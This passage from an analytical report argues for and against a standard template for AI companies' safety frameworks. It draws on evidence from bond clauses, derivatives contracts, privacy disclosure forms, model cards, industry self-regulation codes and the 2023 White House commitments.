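A recommended clause may not be enough, as events after the pari passu ruling show. In August 2014, the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), an industry body, published a model clause stating that the issuing country had no duty to pay its creditors proportionately. Within three months, four countries had issued bonds with four different versions. Ghana kept an exception for mandatory law. Kazakhstan put back the words "in right of payment", which had caused the original trouble. Vietnam and Mexico each made other changes.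 All four included the new disclaimer, and Gelpern, who took part in the group that worked on the reform, reports that everyone claimed to be following the recommendation. A court could reasonably conclude that lawyers who changed such a carefully discussed clause meant something by the change.

METR's draft frameworks carry the same risk, because companies can edit any sentence without marking the change. If METR's text required a company to halt "development" and the company wrote "training" instead, an auditor wouldn't know whether the company meant to exclude other development work or just preferred a shorter word.

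However, a single text can concentrate mistakes. Suppose that 100 contracts use 100 different wordings, each with a 5% chance of a costly misreading. On average, five will be misread. If all 100 use one better text with a 2% chance of a costly misreading, the average falls to two, but a misreading affects all 100 contracts.

Section 2(a)(iii) of the ISDA master agreement excuses a firm from paying while the other side is in default. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some firms that owed it money neither ended their contracts nor paid. An English judge ruled in December 2010 that their obligations could disappear altogether on the last payment date. ISDA wrote in *Off to the Courts Again as a Friend* (2011) that this was at odds with market expectations, and it intervened in the appeal.

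The Court of Appeal decided in 2012 that the debts survived but that the firms didn't have to pay while the default lasted, which could be forever. A New York court had already taken a different view of the same clause. ISDA later published an optional amendment that lets firms put a time limit on the clause. Although ISDA couldn't prevent the dispute or fully control the outcome, it could tell the court what the market had expected and then offer everyone the same amendment. Nobody had been in a position to do that for the pari passu clause in 2000.

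A mistake shared by AI companies would be most dangerous in a test. If all twelve companies used the same biological weapons test and it missed a dangerous ability, they could all release unsafe models at about the same time. With different tests, one company might notice the problem and warn the others. This is another reason to standardise how companies report their tests before standardising the tests themselves.

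### Who would hold the pen

Gelpern expects the membership of the drafting body to cause the most trouble. Governments wouldn't want a private group of large financial firms to write their debt contracts, but a committee of every borrowing government would be unwieldy. Members could rotate, but they would still need a voting rule. Requiring consensus would let one country block a standard it disliked, and any weaker rule would be controversial.

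ISDA's drafting committee has thousands of members, but only a small number are active. The association now admits smaller funds and ordinary companies, but large financial institutions still dominate it. In AI, the planned Standards Authority would begin with three of the largest developers. Smaller companies would be less able to spare people for meetings, and the public would have no seat unless the founders created one. Derivatives traders can protect their own interests when they draft because they bear most of the losses from a bad clause, whereas most of the harm from a bad safety clause would fall on people other than the developers.

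Gelpern also acknowledges that borrowers may not want clear contracts, because varied wording lets a country adjust its terms as its credit rating changes without attracting attention. An AI company that expects to weaken its commitments might dislike a short public schedule for the same reason. Investors could push countries to adopt the standard by paying less for bonds that don't use it, and payment system operators could refuse to handle those bonds. The nearest equivalents for safety frameworks are large customers, insurers and governments that buy AI systems.

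### Small menus

The simplest way to limit departures is to offer a few complete texts and let users choose. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes copyright licences, started in 2002 with eleven combinations of four conditions: crediting the author, not using the work commercially, not changing it, and sharing any adapted version under the same terms. Nearly everyone chose a licence that required credit, so in 2004 Creative Commons made credit compulsory and dropped the five licences without it. The other six remain its core licences, although it has revised their wording and added separate tools, such as the public-domain dedication that METR used for its draft.

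The name of a Creative Commons licence is informative because the organisation lets anyone adapt the text but does not let them call the altered version a Creative Commons licence. An author can grant extra permissions separately without harming readers who rely only on the standard ones. A clearly named licence can still contain vague terms. For example, people still disagree about whether the ban on commercial use applies to a charity that runs advertisements on its website.

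In 2013, Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, introduced four standard contracts for early investments. Each was a version of the SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", which gives an investor the right to shares when the start-up next raises money. The versions offered a cap on the company valuation used to work out the investor's shares, a discount on the share price, both, or neither. The version with neither let the investor claim any better terms that the start-up gave later investors. Y Combinator later dropped the version with both from its standard set, but investors could still negotiate for both terms.

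The SAFE kept its name when its terms changed in 2018, which can mislead founders. The original cap didn't include the new money, but the 2018 cap includes the SAFE money. If two investors each put in $500,000 with a $5 million cap, each would own about 8.3% of the company before the next round under the original version ($500,000 out of $6 million, ignoring shares set aside for staff) and 10% under the 2018 version. A founder who knew only that the deal was "a SAFE with a $5 million cap" couldn't tell which share the investors would get.

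The newer form also states that the parties have changed nothing except the blanks and bracketed terms, so anyone who edits anything else and leaves that sentence in makes a false statement. Side letters are harder to control. Y Combinator publishes one that gives an investor the right to buy more shares in a later round, but parties can privately write others, and outsiders can't easily find out how much those letters change most deals.

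ISDA's experience also suggests that removing options has drawbacks. The 1992 agreement let parties value trades that ended early using either quotations from other dealers or the firm's own calculation of its loss. The 2002 edition replaced both with a single method. This simplified the form, but GlobalCapital reported that traders were less sure of the new method, particularly because a firm could use its own internal data. ISDA had no such difficulty removing another option, which excused a firm from paying a partner that had defaulted. Hardly anyone had chosen it, because it prevented banks from reporting their exposure on a net basis.

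A menu of halting policies could start with three versions. One might require a halt whenever a model crosses a threshold, another only if the safeguards are inadequate, and a third only if competitors also halt. Each version would need an edition number, and a company that added exceptions would lose the right to use the name. The body in charge could review companies' choices after a few years, but if they had all chosen the weakest version, that wouldn't be a good reason to drop the other two. Creative Commons could follow its users' choices because they were deciding about their own work, whereas a company choosing a halting policy is deciding partly about risks to others.

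### Merger agreements stay partly bespoke

Merger lawyers build customised contracts largely from standard wording, but they haven't settled on a standard contract. *The Architecture of Contract Innovation* (Jennejohn, 2018) compares a three-and-a-half-page template from 1930 with modern agreements about twenty times as long. It cites a study of 12,000 agreements, most of which shared only about half their text with the agreement their drafters had started from. It also quotes another scholar's guess that at least 90% of the negotiated terms come from a limited set of standard variants.

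Jennejohn studied how lawyers change one part of an agreement without damaging the others. He mapped a sample of agreements and found many links between provisions. Fewer links would have let lawyers work on each part separately, as they could with agreements that are modular in Smith's sense. Lawyers at three New York firms also worked in different teams from deal to deal, which spreads knowledge of how the provisions fit together. Jennejohn concludes that the lawyers rely heavily on shared experience to coordinate changes, but describes the results as preliminary and doesn't rule out some modular design.

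The thresholds, tests, safeguards and halting rules in a safety framework are probably connected in a similar way. A template can supply good variants of each part, but people who understand the whole framework still have to fit them together. A small developer without such people may be safer with a complete standard policy than with a large library of clauses.

The finding that half the text changes doesn't show how much of the change is useful. Some of it must reflect differences between deals, but the pari passu studies suggest that some may be tinkering. *Precedent Terms* distinguishes boilerplate, which is uniform across deals, from terms that vary between deals and affect the price. When a term affects the price, at least one side has a reason to look closely at it. An AI company can weaken a safety clause without changing any price, so a template might instead require the company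 to explain each departure from it.

### When standard terms kept their meaning

Standard terms have held up best where someone was responsible for interpreting them. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes rules for letters of credit, which banks use to guarantee payment in international trade. It had revised them six times by 2007 and also issues interpretations, to which courts have increasingly deferred, according to Gelpern. A body that maintained a safety template could likewise answer questions such as whether a halt applies to a model that only the company's own staff use. It would have to publish its answers, or two companies could get different answers to the same question.

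Regular use also exposes mistakes quickly, as with the payment terms of a derivatives contract, which banks apply all the time. Section 2(a)(iii) and the pari passu clause matter only after a default, and both surprised people when one occurred. Halting rules are also rarely used, and the pause over Astra is one of the few real cases so far. A body maintaining the template could ask companies to report every decision about halting, including those where they considered a halt and went ahead.

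Standard terms were more likely to lose their meaning when readers checked only that they were present. Gelpern describes a checklist from the data company Bloomberg that has "Yes" beside the name of each clause in a bond but doesn't show which version the bond contains. METR's table of common elements has the same limitation when read without the clauses that METR quotes. *If Boilerplate Could Talk* (2019) draws on interviews with more than 100 officials responsible for the bonds of 28 countries. The officials often seemed to treat the content of a standard term as secondary, and investors showed a similar lack of interest.

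Even contracts that involve expensive lawyers and large sums of money may not have been read closely. *Contractual Howlers* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2023) found many gaps and errors in the contracts for Russian bonds outstanding in 2022. If several leading AI companies used the same safety clause, each might assume that another had checked it, and a smaller company might assume that one of them had.

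Even a well-maintained text becomes hard to use if its corrections are spread across many separate documents. ISDA and another industry body, EMTA, published new definitions for currency trades in 2026, 28 years after the previous edition. According to Mondaq's *28 Years Later ISDA and EMTA Publish the 2026 FX Definitions*, the market had by then grown from about $860 billion to $6.6 trillion, and the collection of supplements had become unwieldy. The new edition combines them in one text, which the two bodies will republish in full whenever they change it, as The Full FX's *ISDA and EMTA Publish 2026 FX Definitions* reports. METR likewise issued each version of its example framework as a complete document, but it doesn't interpret the clauses for companies that have adopted them. The planned Standards Authority hasn't yet said whether it would.

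## Experiments and large samples on standard disclosure forms

People in the bond market often relied on standard terms without reading them closely. Researchers have tested whether a common format helps people who do read privacy notices, which explain what companies do with personal data.

### Testing formats on readers

Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) designed a privacy label modelled partly on the nutrition labels on food, and refined it with two focus groups and a laboratory study of 24 people. In 2010, Kelley, Cesca, Bresee and Cranor published *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, a larger online experiment with 764 participants. Kafalı (2017), in *Usable Privacy*, lists the five formats they compared: an ordinary full-length policy, a "layered" policy with a short summary on top, the standard table, a shorter table and a short standard text. Participants mainly had to find information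 about a company's practices. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label*, readers were faster and more accurate with the new designs than with traditional policies, and enjoyed them more. The researchers had not yet tested whether the label changed which websites people chose to use.

An earlier experiment from the same research group was much less encouraging. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users one policy each, with the company's name replaced by "Acme", and asked four factual questions. The policies came from six companies and appeared in up to three formats: ordinary prose, a layered notice with free text under standard headings, and a Privacy Finder report, which software generated in standard sentences from a machine-readable form.

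The hardest question was whether the company could use the reader's phone number for telemarketing:

| Format | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 39% | 8.2 minutes |
| Layered notice | 28% | 5.7 minutes |
| Privacy Finder report | 61% | 5.5 minutes |

With three possible answers, guessing would have been right about 33% of the time, so readers of the layered notices did slightly worse than chance. Only three of the companies had a layered version, but the order is the same for those three alone, at about 35%, 28% and 67%. The short notice often left out telemarketing, and few people seem to have clicked through to the full policy. Readers still rated the layered notices easier to understand than the other two formats, so a summary can seem clearer even when it leaves people with the wrong answer.

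The Privacy Finder report did better because it required companies to disclose whether they telemarketed. But format made no significant difference on a question about sharing email addresses. Companies could also add their own text to the report. One wrote that it did not currently support telemarketing, directly above an automatic statement that it might use the data for telemarketing. Two other companies had identical practices on opting out of marketing email, but 79% of readers understood one report and 51% understood the other, apparently because the first company had added an extra link at the end.

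McDonald and colleagues advised against regulating the format of online policies at that stage. However, each participant saw only one policy, so the experiment did not test the main supposed advantage of a standard format, that people learn where to look and can then compare companies. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), which advises on applying behavioural research, also classed the evidence for summary tables as mixed. The design of the standard matters a great deal, and common headings alone may do harm.

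### A form for every American bank

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires US financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information. Hochhauser (2001), in *Lost in the Fine Print*, analysed 60 of the early notices and found that readers needed three or four years of college to follow them.

Federal regulators then commissioned a better form. The report on the prototype, published by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2006), set the goals of comprehension, comparability and compliance. The designers kept the wording neutral and tested the form only on paper. Out-Law News' *Privacy notices work best in table form, says US Government research* reported that a table rated highest on a range of measures in a later test for the government. Eight agencies issued the final two-page form in 2009.

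The form's table lists up to seven fixed reasons for sharing data, such as "For our affiliates to market to you". Beside each, the bank states whether it shares data for that reason and whether the customer can limit the sharing. A bank that doesn't share has to write "no", whereas in an ordinary policy it can leave the subject out.

Banks didn't have to use the form, but those that used it correctly received a safe harbour, meaning regulators would treat their notices as meeting the law's content requirements. The agencies ended the equivalent protection for older sample clauses after 2010. Banks adopted the form widely, and the protection probably helped, though nobody can separate its effect from the convenience of a free, finished document. Banks also had to send some kind of notice, so the agencies only had to persuade them to use this one, which is easier than persuading a company to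 make a disclosure it could avoid.

Because the rows are always the same, a program can find the row about affiliates in thousands of notices and copy the answer. Cranor and colleagues (2016) did this in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, automatically collecting and evaluating 6,191 notices. They found large differences even between institutions of the same type, and higher rates of sharing among large institutions and those based in the north-east. They also found errors that few people would have found by reading one notice at a time. Some institutions contradicted themselves within a single notice, and others didn't let customers limit sharing where the law required it.

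Cranor also built a public website that let ordinary customers compare banks across the whole industry. *See How Your Bank's Privacy Policies Compare* (2014) used it to look for large Florida banks that let customers opt out of every category of sharing. The results were disappointing, and the article called the site "a great tool, but not a great reality".

A decade later, Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, examined the websites of 2,073 of the largest US banks and found notices under the act for 2,004 of them, mostly on the standard form. Seventy-seven percent of the banks shared data for their own marketing, but only 3% shared it with unrelated companies for those companies' marketing. Nearly all now offered the opt-outs the act requires, and violations were less common than in the study by Cranor and colleagues. Public comparison may have encouraged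 banks to correct their notices, but the two samples differ, and regulators may have had more influence.

The form saved Xian and colleagues a lot of work. Software extracted the answers from the tables, and the researchers then checked them. The banks' other privacy policies had no common format, so trained readers had to annotate the statements by hand.

These other policies also showed how much the form left out. Of the 915 banks with the standard notice and at least one other policy, 505 (55%) answered "no" to some kind of sharing on the form but described related sharing elsewhere. Most of these banks probably answered truthfully, because the form covers financial information and a "no" about unrelated companies refers only to sharing for those companies' own marketing. A bank can give that answer while letting advertisers track visitors to its website, but a customer who read only the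 form would be misled.

Fixed categories also give companies a reason to choose the one with fewer duties. Banks must offer an opt-out when they share data with unrelated companies for those companies' marketing, but not when they share it for "joint marketing" with other financial firms. On the standard form, 879 banks reported sharing for joint marketing and 65 reported sharing for unrelated companies' marketing. Xian and colleagues warn that some banks may be using the joint marketing label to avoid offering an opt-out, though they don't show that any did. A safety template that imposed fewer duties on "internal testing" than on "internal deployment" would create the same incentive.

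### Model cards and the transparency index

AI developers already have a voluntary template, the model card. This is a short document, published with a model, that has conventional sections on topics such as training, evaluation and limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in October 2022. About 43% of the models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

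| Section | All cards with the section filled in | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had built their models but mostly left out how well the models worked or where they failed. Training sections were becoming more common, while limitations and evaluation sections were becoming rarer. These findings come from a keyword search, so a single vague sentence could count as a completed section.

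The effort of writing model cards doesn't seem to explain why developers leave them blank. As an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, at about 40 minutes each. Liang and colleagues then compared downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group, and by 29% for the second batch of 16. If a card takes less than an hour and might attract users, developers who leave it blank probably don't consider it a priority, or would rather not disclose the model's weaknesses.

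The 2022 data are old, and most of those models came from individuals and small teams. In a newer sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. It had apparently become normal to report evaluations, but the newer sample is small and was chosen differently, so it can't establish a trend.

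For large companies, the best source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. A change in its method came close to a trial of a standard form. In 2023, the researchers gathered public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports organised around the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They evidently disclosed more when asked specific questions by someone who would publish their scores. However, the two years didn't cover all the same companies, and the 2024 average excluded those that refused to submit a report.

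The gain didn't last. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap is the problem that led OpenAI to build a second cyber test for Astra.

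Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025, made several of them stricter, and scored some companies that hadn't submitted a report. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top three.

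Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to earn an excellent one. If so, a public template for safety frameworks would improve the weakest documents more than the best.

### Three ways a form fails

A blank section is the easiest failure to see. More than four-fifths of model cards had no section on limitations, and a program could count the omissions. But a missing section could mean that the developer found no limitations, never looked, or looked and kept quiet. The bank form reduces this ambiguity by requiring a "no". A safety template could go further and make the company choose between "we make no commitment", "not yet decided" and "does not apply", with a reason. This is partly meant to make it uncomfortable for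 a company to publish "we make no commitment" under "Conditions for halting development".

**Stock phrases** are harder to catch because the field looks filled in. Xian and colleagues found 115 banks that claimed not to share data "except as permitted by law" or something similar. The phrase sounds strict but rules out only illegal sharing, and 96 of those banks reported on the standard form that they shared data for marketing. Some banks put such a phrase in the form's box for other information. Cranor (2013) describes a clearer case, in which websites entered invalid codes in a machine-readable privacy form. A popular browser blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable form, so sites had a reason to enter whatever the browser would accept, true or not.

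Identical wording can still be informative when it reports a measured number. Model-building software had automatically inserted about 85% of the environmental sections in the model cards. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the software also tracked the carbon emissions from training.

A missing field is probably the most dangerous failure, because a reader of the completed form can't notice it. Xian and colleagues detected third-party marketing cookies on 1,252 bank websites, but only 184 of the banks mentioned them in any policy. The bank form has no row for cookies. Its designers made it for paper and for a law about financial records, before banks moved much of their business onto websites and apps. The problem may be made worse by the safe harbour, which a bank risks losing if it alters the form.

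A safety template would go out of date faster. A template with blanks only for thresholds and safeguards would have had no place for the hacking incident that led OpenAI to pause training for two weeks. Ending with an open question, such as "What else would change a reader's view of this risk?", would help a little, but a company with something to hide could leave it blank. Xian and colleagues found the cookies by inspecting the websites, and someone would likewise have to inspect AI companies' practices.

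Whoever maintains the form can also add questions, but this makes results harder to compare across years. This happened to the transparency index, whose 2025 average isn't directly comparable with its 2024 average. Scoring companies on both the old and new questions for one year would show how much of a change in scores came from the change in questions.

### From bank customers to expert readers

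A bank's answers on a disclosure form describe what it does now, whereas the central promises in a safety framework are about what a company would do if a future model proved dangerous. But some parts of a framework also describe the present, such as whether the company has a risk committee, when an outsider last audited it and whether evaluators may publish their findings. These facts fit in a table, and the bank studies support standardising them fairly directly.

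Conditional promises need more columns. The bank form pairs "Does the bank share?" with "Can you limit this sharing?", and the second answer often matters more. A halting rule could have a similar pair:

| | Halts training if safeguards aren't ready? | Can the company's leadership waive this? |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | No |
| Company B | Yes | Yes |

Readers could see at once that Company B has promised much less. But two companies with identical rows could still have very different thresholds, just as the meaning of a bank's "no" depends on what counts as personal information. The table would have to link to each company's threshold, and readers would have to follow the link, which most readers of the layered notices apparently didn't do.

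Regulators and researchers are more likely than the participants in McDonald's study to open the full document, so a short form should mislead them less. Journalists and customers may still read only the short form. Expert readers also need the detail, so a short form should accompany the framework, not replace it. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* makes a related case against the pressure to shorten privacy policies.

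Searchability matters less for twelve frameworks than for thousands of bank notices, because a few determined people can read all twelve. It would matter more if smaller developers also published frameworks, or if researchers wanted to follow every version. Experts would also benefit if frameworks explicitly answered questions that now require interpretation. The specialists who scored the frameworks disagreed about whether Microsoft or xAI had made the stronger promise to halt, and a required answer about waivers might have settled the disagreement.

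Before anyone adopts a template, researchers could test its effect in an experiment. They could give policy specialists two companies' frameworks, either in their original form or with a standard table in front, and describe a model that has just crossed a threshold. The specialists would say what each company had to do next and how confident they were. At least one scenario should depend on a fact that the table leaves out, to test whether the specialists notice that it is missing.

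## Whether companies that sign a common code act on it

A template could make safety frameworks easier to read without changing what companies do. No group of AI companies has yet adopted one, so the best evidence on conduct comes from other industries, where researchers have compared signatories of a common code with other companies.

The main difficulty with these studies is that companies usually choose whether to join. If members of an environmental code cut their pollution by 10% while non-members cut theirs by 5%, the code may have caused the difference, or companies that were already cleaning up may have been more willing to join. The comparison can also understate the code's effect, if companies with bad records join for protection.

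### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

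The pollution code had the same wording for every company, but it called only for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce. A company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. The Seoul commitments similarly let each company set its own thresholds.

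King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. 130 of these firms were members of the programme in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. The members were large firms and owned about a third of the facilities.

Facilities had to report their emissions to the federal Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm improved on this measure if its facilities became cleaner relative to similar ones.

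Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The gap in yearly improvement was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. In a stricter test, King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that membership helped.

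After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

King and Lenox offer an explanation that also applies to templates. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike. After an accident, a company can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox didn't measure this effect, but the large number of dirtier firms among the members is consistent with it.

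Companies should find it harder to hide inaction behind a common code if it requires each of them to publish comparable facts. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, gave outsiders a shared label and little else. A safety template with a field for the number of outside tests would expose differences between companies. If each company only had to state whether it "conducts appropriate testing", the template would be much closer to Responsible Care.

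### Dirtier members with fewer accidents

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that King and Lenox did too little to account for firms choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust some of the data on plant output, because a plant whose output fell by 20% should have reported a ratio of 0.8, but some plants might have written 8 or 80.

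Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own method uses conditions at a firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions still change with the company's predicted chance of joining, the programme is a plausible cause. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana. They used statistical tests to check for this.

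The study found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants released 7–9% more toxic air pollution per employee than they would have outside the programme. A later version with more plants estimated a 15.9% increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, but a better method produced a less favourable estimate of the programme's effect.

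The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. This time, they predicted membership from regulatory pressure over pollution, assuming this pressure affects accidents only through membership. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

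So one code, with no outside checks, seems to have worked for accidents but not for pollution. A likely reason is that an accident damages a company's own equipment, injures its staff and brings it bad publicity, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may have followed the programme's advice where it served their own interests. By the same reasoning, an AI company that adopted a template would probably follow the section on protecting its model weights more closely than a section on harms that its competitors' models could cause just as easily.

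Responsible Care also protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after Responsible Care began. Outsiders may have had good reason to be reassured about accidents, if members were having fewer of them. But they may also have been reassured about pollution, where members had done nothing to justify it.

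### Adding outside auditors

Responsible Care, which had relied on companies to grade themselves, made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification reduced emissions by members of a voluntary program, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. For example, if members' emissions had fallen by 20% and other plants' by 18%, only the difference of two percentage points could have been attributed to certification. They also adjusted for the kinds of firm that join.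 They found no discernible effect on average.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied a similar comparison to 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

These results are evidence against the view that audits can make a weak code effective. One explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting goals and tracking progress. They had no fixed level of emissions to hold it to, so a company with modest goals and good records could pass. By 2002, government rules also covered about 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do many of the same things anyway.

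The 2026 White House accord includes a promise of outside auditors. The chemical industry's experience is a reason to have them assess results against a standard, as well as internal controls.

Responsible Care is still running, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, it is unclear how much of that fall the programme caused.

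### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, published in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and prepare to correct problems. In the early years, setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and audits continued every year. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't specify how clean a facility must be.

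Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities covered by clean air laws, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of the rules.

They first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, past compliance, number of government inspections and surroundings. They then estimated the certificate's effect on compliance, correcting for unmeasured reasons why some facilities join. Certification cut the share of time facilities spent in breach by about seven percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

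Much of that estimate comes from the correction. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The model's estimate is larger because it includes an adjustment for how the facilities that joined would have done without the certificate, which it puts at worse than average. This adjustment rests partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. The assumption is reasonable because the rules mostly cover equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution, but a facility with high emissions might also have more equipment that can go wrong. Potoski and Prakash report that other versions of the model gave the same result, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is less certain.

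In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski reported that certified facilities also pollute less on average. They again used a model that corrects for the choice to join.

They think the outside audits discourage deliberate shirking, while the management system catches breaches that come from ignorance of the rules. They had no direct evidence for either explanation, though managers and regulators they interviewed often made the point about audits. Later results count against a simple version of the first explanation, because researchers could detect no change after Responsible Care added audits.

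The two findings are easier to reconcile if a management system's effect depends on the target. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law. A facility's managers could look up exactly what the law required, and a government inspector might come to check. A management system helps a company meet a target that someone else has set, but it may help much less when the company sets its own, as most AI companies do in their safety frameworks. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if the laws behind it were weaker.

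An average can also hide large differences between certified facilities, because they all hold the same certificate. Audits of AI companies could have the same problem. If auditors could only pass or fail a company, a company that rehearsed its halting procedure every quarter and one that had merely written it down might both pass. Graded results would help readers tell them apart.

### Codes that let companies explain their departures

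Since the 1990s, companies listed in the UK have reported on how they follow a common code of corporate governance. The code says, for example, that the chair and chief executive should be different people. A company can depart from a provision if it explains why, a rule known as "comply or explain".

This combines a template with a bespoke document, much like ISDA's printed form and schedule, except that a company also has to give a reason for each departure from the template. If a common safety template required outside testing before every major release, a company might explain that it had released a minor update without it because the model's abilities hadn't changed.

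Companies could fill these explanations with stock phrases, as some banks did on the standard privacy form. A sentence such as "the board considers the present arrangements appropriate" would fit almost any departure from almost any code. A company may also comply with a provision that doesn't suit it because complying attracts fewer questions. If the rule applied to AI companies, someone would have to read the explanations and reject empty ones. Shareholders can do this for a governance code, and they have money at stake. Most people affected by a safety framework have less influence over the company than a shareholder does.

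A template could list facts to include in each explanation, such as what the company did instead, who approved it and when the company will reconsider. Companies could still answer badly, but readers would spot a missing name or date more easily than a weak argument.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The closest AI case is a set of eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, security, reporting of flaws by outsiders, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society and work on major social problems.

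The companies signed almost the same text, but its scope differed. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have released a model that the commitments covered.

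In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. (The paper gives both 54% and 53.3%, and the company scores it lists average 52.5%.) OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, although it had signed about a year after the others. The same promises therefore came with very different amounts of public evidence:

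| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Helping citizens understand AI and its limits | 0 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Sharing information with government | 2 |
| Testing for all the risks listed in the text | 2 |
| Giving power to trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |

Companies were most likely to report what they would have wanted to advertise anyway. They did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but scores with 11 zeros and no full marks could not average that much.) Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which is more surprising, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

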